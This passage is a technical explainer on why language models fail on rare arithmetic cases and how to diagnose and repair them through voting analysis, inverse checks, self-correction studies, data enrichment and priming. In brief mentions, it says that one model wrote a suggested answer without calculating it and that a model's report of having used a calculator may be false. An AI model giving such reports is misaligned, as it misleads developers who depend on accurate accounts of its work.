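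*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains its answer in a further computation, which starts from the finished answer and doesn't have to use the process that produced it. Reading more explanations can't show whether they describe that process, because a model may leave out a factor that influenced the explanation. Even if a model gives a sensible reason for omitting a minus sign, the developer still has to test that reason against the model's errors or its activations.

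*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) proposes that a model can learn to describe its own mechanisms better than another model could, because it has privileged access to them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that such an advantage follows from the architecture, since a model already works with its own representations while another model has to translate them, and does not count it as introspection in the psychological sense. For debugging arithmetic, the accuracy of the description matters more than whether the ability counts as introspection.

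### Why skewed training makes checking harder

A model uses the same weights to check an answer as to produce it, so its checks are least reliable on the types of problem it most often gets wrong. Suppose it checks 3 − 8 = 5 by working out 3 − 8 again. If it gets this type of problem right 99% of the time, the second attempt will expose almost any error. If it gets only 5% right, the second attempt will usually confirm the wrong answer, and may lead the model to reject a correct one.

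Rare problem types also have little weight in the training loss, whether the model is learning to write answers, verdicts or confidence levels. If a type makes up 1 in 10,000 problems, a set of 10,000 confidence examples would contain about one problem of that type. With a labeling method like that of Lin and colleagues, its label would be the average accuracy of a much larger group of problems.

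A model's explanation of its answer gives no sign that the model struggles with a particular type of sum. Descriptions of column addition are common in text and apply to every sum, so a model can describe the method as fluently after wrongly answering 901 to 555 + 446 as after a correct answer.

### Why voting fails on systematic errors

A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers to the same question and take the most frequent one. Suppose each independent sample is correct with probability *p* and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. With an odd number *n* of samples, the vote is correct with probability

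$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| One sample correct | Vote of 5 correct | Vote of 21 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 82.6% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 17.4% |
| 5% | 0.1% | about 1 in a billion |

Majority voting helps when *p*, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above one half, and hurts when it is below. If a model leaves out the minus sign in 95% of samples, a single sample has a 5% chance of being right, but a vote of five has almost none. The samples also agree just as strongly as they would if 95% were correct, so it is impossible to tell the two cases apart by measuring agreement.

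The correct answer can win with less than half the votes if the errors are spread over many different answers, as might happen with random slips in a long multiplication. A missing minus sign always gives the same wrong answer, so if that is the only error, the correct answer needs more than half the votes.

Sampling can still help with diagnosis, because the share of samples at temperature 1 that include the minus sign shows how close the model is to writing it. If the share is just under one half, a small change in the prompt or the training data might be enough to make the model write the sign, but a share near zero means a much larger correction is needed.

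### Checking with a different calculation

A check is more useful if it doesn't repeat the calculation that failed. The model can, for example, write out its working. Each token it writes is fed into the bottom layer at the next step, so a result from the upper layers becomes available to the whole network. If the model writes 5 + 8 = 13 before judging a solution with 16 in both places, its consistency heads can compare the 13 with the 16s.

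A model can also check *a* − *b* = *c* with the inverse calculation, adding *c* and *b* and comparing the result with *a*. If it has answered 5 to 3 − 8, the check gives 5 + 8 = 13, which doesn't match 3. Here the check is an ordinary addition instead of a subtraction with a negative answer. Qwen3-8B solved ordinary additions almost every time, even though it left out most minus signs.

The inverse can also make a carry cascade easier to check. In 555 + 446 = 1001, the tens digits add to 9, and so do the hundreds digits. The inverse is 1001 − 446, where both of those columns are 0 − 4 and require a borrow whatever happens further right. A model that looks only one column ahead could therefore do this check even if it couldn't reliably do the addition.

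If a column's digits add to 9, its answer digit is 0 when a carry comes in and 9 when none does. When the model then subtracts the second operand from the answer, the need for a borrow is uncertain only if the answer digit equals the second operand's digit, which happens in one in ten such columns. For example, 9 + 0 with an incoming carry becomes 0 − 0 in the subtraction. This argument is based only on the digits, so it would need testing on real models.

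The inverse calculation should be in a separate prompt that doesn't show the original problem, and a line of code can then compare the result with the original number. If the prompt includes the problem, the model may write the expected number without calculating it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards from a suggested answer.

A calculator avoids the problem of shared weights if the model enters the right numbers and copies the result correctly. But if the model decides when to use the calculator, it has to recognise which problems it is likely to get wrong. A rule that sends every calculation to the calculator doesn't depend on that ability. The developer should check the program's log to confirm that the calculator was used, because the model's report may be false.

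### Correcting an answer after writing it

Models that write long working sometimes notice a mistake partway through and correct it. To find out why others don't, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished response. The test covers very easy questions with wrong answers, GSM8K solutions with inserted reasoning errors, and harder solutions that contain genuine errors by language models. It measures a blind spot:

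$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own response, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

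Tsui traces this to another skew, the rarity of corrections in the training data. In five ordinary tuning sets, including one for OLMo 2, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "But" or "However". In two sets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. The counts include ordinary uses of "but", so real corrections must be even rarer than they suggest. Examples that correct an error on a rare type of problem would be rarer still.

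Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that contained corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%, although over 98% of the examples weren't about mathematics. The model apparently learned a general habit of reconsidering. When its own response to a GSM8K problem contained an error, it still reached the right answer only 36% of the time.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without any extra training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it scored with reasoning on. But every problem in the test contained an error, so these scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

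Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was slightly better at recovering from errors in its own GSM8K solutions than from errors in the user's message (91.6% against 88.9%).

These high scores come mainly from tests in which the researcher inserted someone else's errors. A model can often solve such problems itself, so a prompt to reconsider is enough. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The set included factual as well as mathematical errors, and Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on how many the models could have caught. Even so, the figures suggest that overcoming the blind spot would fix only a small part of a systematic failure on a rare case type, unless the second attempt uses a different calculation.

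## Correcting the training distribution and testing again

If a targeted test shows that a model fails on a rare type of problem, the obvious repair is to train it on more problems of that type. A developer can do this in four steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on each case type, including the common ones.
2. Generate new problems of the failing type and raise its share of the training set.
3. Retrain the model, and train a control model on the same amount of extra data of the ordinary kind.
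4. Test both models on fresh problems, covering the repaired type and the types that were already common.

The control matters because extra training alone can raise accuracy. The test on common types has to be large because any drop in accuracy on them may be small. With 1,000 problems per test, the difference between two scores near 99% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a real drop of one point could easily be mistaken for chance.

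### Enriching additions and subtractions

Quirke and colleagues used enrichment to repair three faults in their early models. They left 40% of the training data random and changed the other 60% as follows:

- For cascades, they changed some digits of one operand so that those columns summed to 9. For example, 347 + 285 could become 347 + 655 = 1002.
- For negative answers, they added 1 to every digit of the second operand except the 9s. This turns 325 − 318 = 7 into 325 − 429 = −104.
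- For equal operands, they raised the share of six-digit problems from 0.0001% to 0.6%, because the model had answered −000000 instead of +000000.

These changes differ greatly in size. Equal operands became 6,000 times as common, with about two such problems in every five batches instead of almost none. If the generator changed each digit with probability one half, the chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through at least four more would rise from 0.0045% to about 2%. But with uniformly drawn operands, adding 1 to the digits of the second operand raises the share of negative answers only from about 50% to 60%. It also removes every 0 from that operand, which is one reason to keep part of the data random.

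### What the error counts show

The researchers trained 46 models and tested each on a million questions. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten errors on each operation they had learned.

| Training | Models | Fewer than ten errors |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 |
| Both, from scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Both, starting from an addition model | 14 | 10 |

Enrichment therefore didn't guarantee success, especially for subtraction. The counts also don't show how much enrichment helped, because there are no matching models trained on purely random data.

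The paper doesn't state whether the million test questions were random or enriched. The one-layer model's results suggest they were random. It failed on 1.26% of five-digit additions, and its known weakness is sums like 555 + 446, where a carry passes through at least two further columns. Such sums make up 1.35% of random five-digit additions, but would make up about 13% of a test set enriched like the training data, if the generator changed half of the digits.

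If the questions were random, the test gives good evidence that some repairs worked but almost none for others. About 400 of a million random 13-digit additions have a carry that passes through at least four further columns. The 13-digit addition model made only one error, so it must have solved nearly all of these. Half of the subtractions would have negative answers, so any model that made fewer than ten errors can handle them. But equal operands are so rare in random problems that checking the repair for them requires a targeted test.

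### Telling a data limit from a capacity limit

Adding examples can't fix a failure if the model is too small to do the calculation. The paper says that enriching the training data lowers the loss, but it also lists adding cascade examples among the changes that sped up training without lowering the loss. The second statement probably refers to one-layer models, since another change on the same list adds attention heads while keeping one layer.

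Adding a layer made a much larger difference. A one-layer model with three heads still had a loss of 0.094 after 30,000 steps. A two-layer model with three heads and the same random seed reached 0.000000016 in half as many steps and made no errors on a million additions. Two layers with only two heads were not enough. The second layer probably helps because it can combine results that the first has computed for separate columns.

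To find out which limit applies, a developer can vary the data and the model size separately and compare the results:

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model solves the rare problems it trained on but not new ones | Too few different examples |
| Accuracy on new problems rises each time the type's share rises | Too little data of that type |
| More examples speed up training but the final loss stays the same, and a larger model lowers it | Too small a model |
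| A model of the same size succeeds with another random seed | An unlucky training run |

The last row matters because one success is enough to show that a model size can work. Two of the subtraction models were the same size and were trained on eight-digit operands for the same number of steps, but one made 1 error in a million and the other made 487. So two layers and three heads are enough for eight-digit subtraction, and the second model's errors must have another cause. Similarly, a 14-digit addition model made 199 errors, while a 15-digit model of the same size made only 10 after a third more training.

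Models of different sizes should also train until their loss stops falling. Zhao and colleagues found that models with 20 million and 100 million parameters needed more steps to learn four-operand addition than one with 10 million. Stopping all three at the same step could make the larger models look less capable.

### When one repair exposes another fault

A repair can work without raising the overall score much, because a problem may require several skills that the model lacks. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* shows this with models that trained on every two-digit sum and failed on three-digit ones.

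After the models were also trained on the two-digit sums in the three-digit layout, they treated the hundreds digit of the answer as a marker for a carry. The researchers then added problems aimed at this mistake and gave a control the same amount of duplicate data. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, the targeted problems raised the share of answers with the right thousands and hundreds digits from 0.02% to 69%. The control reached 0.12%, so the improvement depended on the content of the added problems, not just their number.

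However, only 3.3% of the answers were completely correct, because the models now attached the wrong tens and units to the right upper digits. A further experiment compared fixes. Extra practice on the upper digits gave 33% correct answers, about the same as the control's 31%. Practice on the lower digits alone gave 40%, and practice on the lower digits together with the correct upper digits gave 54%. In a larger model, this last method reached 73%, and most of the remaining wrong answers with correct upper digits were wrong only in the tens digit.

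The first repair raised accuracy on whole answers by only about three percentage points, so a developer who measured nothing else might have abandoned the repair. Scoring each digit shows that it worked and what to repair next. These models were extremely small, so larger ones may not have the same faults in the same order.

### Adding a few examples of a missing type

Enrichment can work with a small share of the training data. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits. It failed completely when the first number had six digits or more. They then included 50 numbers with 35 digits among the 5,000 first operands in the training set, a method they call priming. The retrained model scored close to 100% on both five-digit and 35-digit numbers.

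The new problems used the same 50 long numbers throughout, but the training procedure drew a new second operand each time, so the model could see up to about 50,000 different products. It processed 75,000 long problems before it learned the task.

Priming failed with fewer than 25 long numbers. The number needed grew slowly with training set size, from 30 for 1,000 first operands to 100 for 100,000. It also depended on the target length, since extending the model to six digits took only 10 examples.

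The alternative was fine-tuning, in which the model learned the short problems and then trained only on long ones. Fine-tuning required 1,000 long numbers, and the model lost its ability to multiply short ones. Priming avoided this loss because it kept the short problems in the training set.

Priming improved accuracy only on the lengths that the researchers added. A model primed with 35-digit numbers did not learn the lengths in between, and one primed with even lengths failed on odd ones. Covering every length from 6 to 35 took 500 examples, or 10% of the training set, and gave over 95% accuracy at each length. A developer who adds examples of one rare type should therefore also test similar types, such as cascades that are one column shorter.

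Later work has used priming outside ordinary arithmetic. *Reconstructing conformal field theoretical compositions with Transformers* (2026) trained models to identify the components of theories in physics. Accuracy on a range of larger theories missing from the original data reached about 97% when the added examples equalled 1% of that data. *Assign and Add* (2026) varied the share of two-variable problems in a form of modular addition and measured accuracy on them at each share, which can show how much enrichment is enough. The model needed about a quarter of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in training before it could add new pairs, so a handful of examples isn't always sufficient.

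Models can solve some types of problem missing from their training data without being given examples of them. Jelassi and colleagues' models could add much longer numbers than they had trained on if they represented the distance between tokens instead of each token's absolute position. After training on numbers of up to five digits, the best of these models got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right. Models with absolute positions got at most 3.1% right even at six digits. At 20 digits, almost all the errors in the model the researchers examined were on sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row, so the change helped more with length than with cascades of carries.

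*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes a model that trained first on additions of up to 10 digits, then on its own answers to progressively longer problems, up to 19 digits. Random sums seldom contain long cascades of carries, so the researchers built a test set with at least 500 problems for each cascade length. The model could handle up to 20 cascading carries without having seen such cases in training.

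### Changing how the model reaches the answer

Other remedies change what the model has to write instead of which problems it sees. Reversing the answer's digits lets a model start with the units, but negative answers are still difficult because even the units digit depends on the sign.

The benefit of reversal also depends on the setting. Lee and colleagues found that it helped their small models, but that fine-tuning on reversed answers can reduce accuracy in models pretrained on the usual order. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with four operands, models learned faster with the usual order than with the reversed one.

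Writing out the working had a larger effect in the same experiments. The standard model needed about 60,000 steps. A model that first grouped the digits by column needed 10,000, and one that also wrote each column's sum needed only 1,000. For 811 + 856, the second kind of working would be 100(16) + 10(6) + 1(7) = 1667. The savings in computation are somewhat smaller than the savings in steps, because each written-out example contains more tokens.

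Instruction tuning nearly eliminated missing minus signs in most of the models that Jobanputra and colleagues tested, although the tuned models could also write longer answers. A calculator handles common and rare types of problem equally well, but it returns the wrong sign if the model enters 8 − 3 when the problem calls for 3 − 8.

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Types that are rare because of how the generator draws numbers | Skew in properties that the sampling ignores |
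| Enrichment | A known rare type | Untested types and limits of model size |
| Priming | A missing type, with few examples | Neighbouring types without examples |
| Reversed answers | Looking ahead for carries | The sign of a subtraction |
| Written-out working | Calculations that break into simple steps | Errors within a difficult step |
| Instruction tuning | Habits such as omitting the minus sign | Types that are scarce in the tuning data |
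| Calculator | The calculation itself | Choosing and entering the calculation, and copying the result |

Developers can combine these remedies. For example, if a base model omits minus signs, a developer could tune it on negative answers with written-out working and include enough positive answers that it doesn't learn to write a minus sign every time.

### The cost to common cases

When enriched problems replace ordinary ones, the training data contains fewer examples of the common types. If 60% of the data is enriched and a common type occurs only in the random 40%, training has to run 2.5 times as long to include the same number of its problems. The longer run takes more computing time but doesn't reduce accuracy if the generator can produce unlimited data. If the amount of training is fixed, accuracy on the common types may fall.

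Zhao and colleagues measured such a delay in sorting. They trained one model on lists of four-digit numbers and another on a mixture of three-digit and four-digit numbers, so the second also had to learn to compare lengths. The first model took 130 steps to reach 80% accuracy on first digits, and the second took 310. The researchers attribute the delay to competition between the skills, but the second model also had less practice with the kind of list used in the test, which contained only four-digit numbers. Such lists made up all of the first model's training data and only a sixteenth of the second's.

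The mixture also caused temporary errors. In the list 2774, 524, 996, 875, the smallest number is 524, but a model that compares first digits without checking length will start its answer with 2. At step 150, the model made this mistake on 78% of such lists. The error rate later fell, so testing only at step 150 would have made the balanced training set look much worse than it was.

Accuracy on common cases can also fall substantially. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, adding the three-digit layout to the training data raised accuracy on small numbers in that layout from 0.08% to 44%, but accuracy on the original two-digit layout fell from 92% to 59%. The model had only one layer and a width of 16, so it may have been too small to learn both.

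In another test, Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an addition model into new models, then trained them on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. Most still made fewer than ten errors in a million additions, but an 11-digit model made 11,066. An 11-digit model that learned both operations from scratch made none. The researchers also tried to protect the addition skill by restoring the copied weights every 100 steps. When they restored all of these weights, the model made 17 errors in a million additions and 3,120 in a million subtractions, so the protection mainly interfered with learning subtraction.

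Enrichment could also make a model overcorrect. If a model omits the minus sign because it ignores the order of the operands, raising the share of negative answers from 10% to 60% could make it write a minus sign in every subtraction. Testing pairs such as 3 − 8 and 8 − 3 would reveal this error. A model trained on many problems with equal operands might also start answering zero when the operands are only close, as in 745 − 744.

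Replacing easy problems with hard ones may not improve accuracy even on the hard ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) compared two training mixtures for models that learn from whether their final answers are correct. One mixture used difficulty levels 10, 13, 17 and 20, and the other used levels 17, 18, 19 and 20. Both had the same share of level 20 problems and the same training budget. Including the simpler problems substantially improved accuracy at level 20. This suggests keeping short carries in the mixture when adding long cascades, since the model may need the easier cases to learn the harder ones, although the experiment didn't test rare types of arithmetic.
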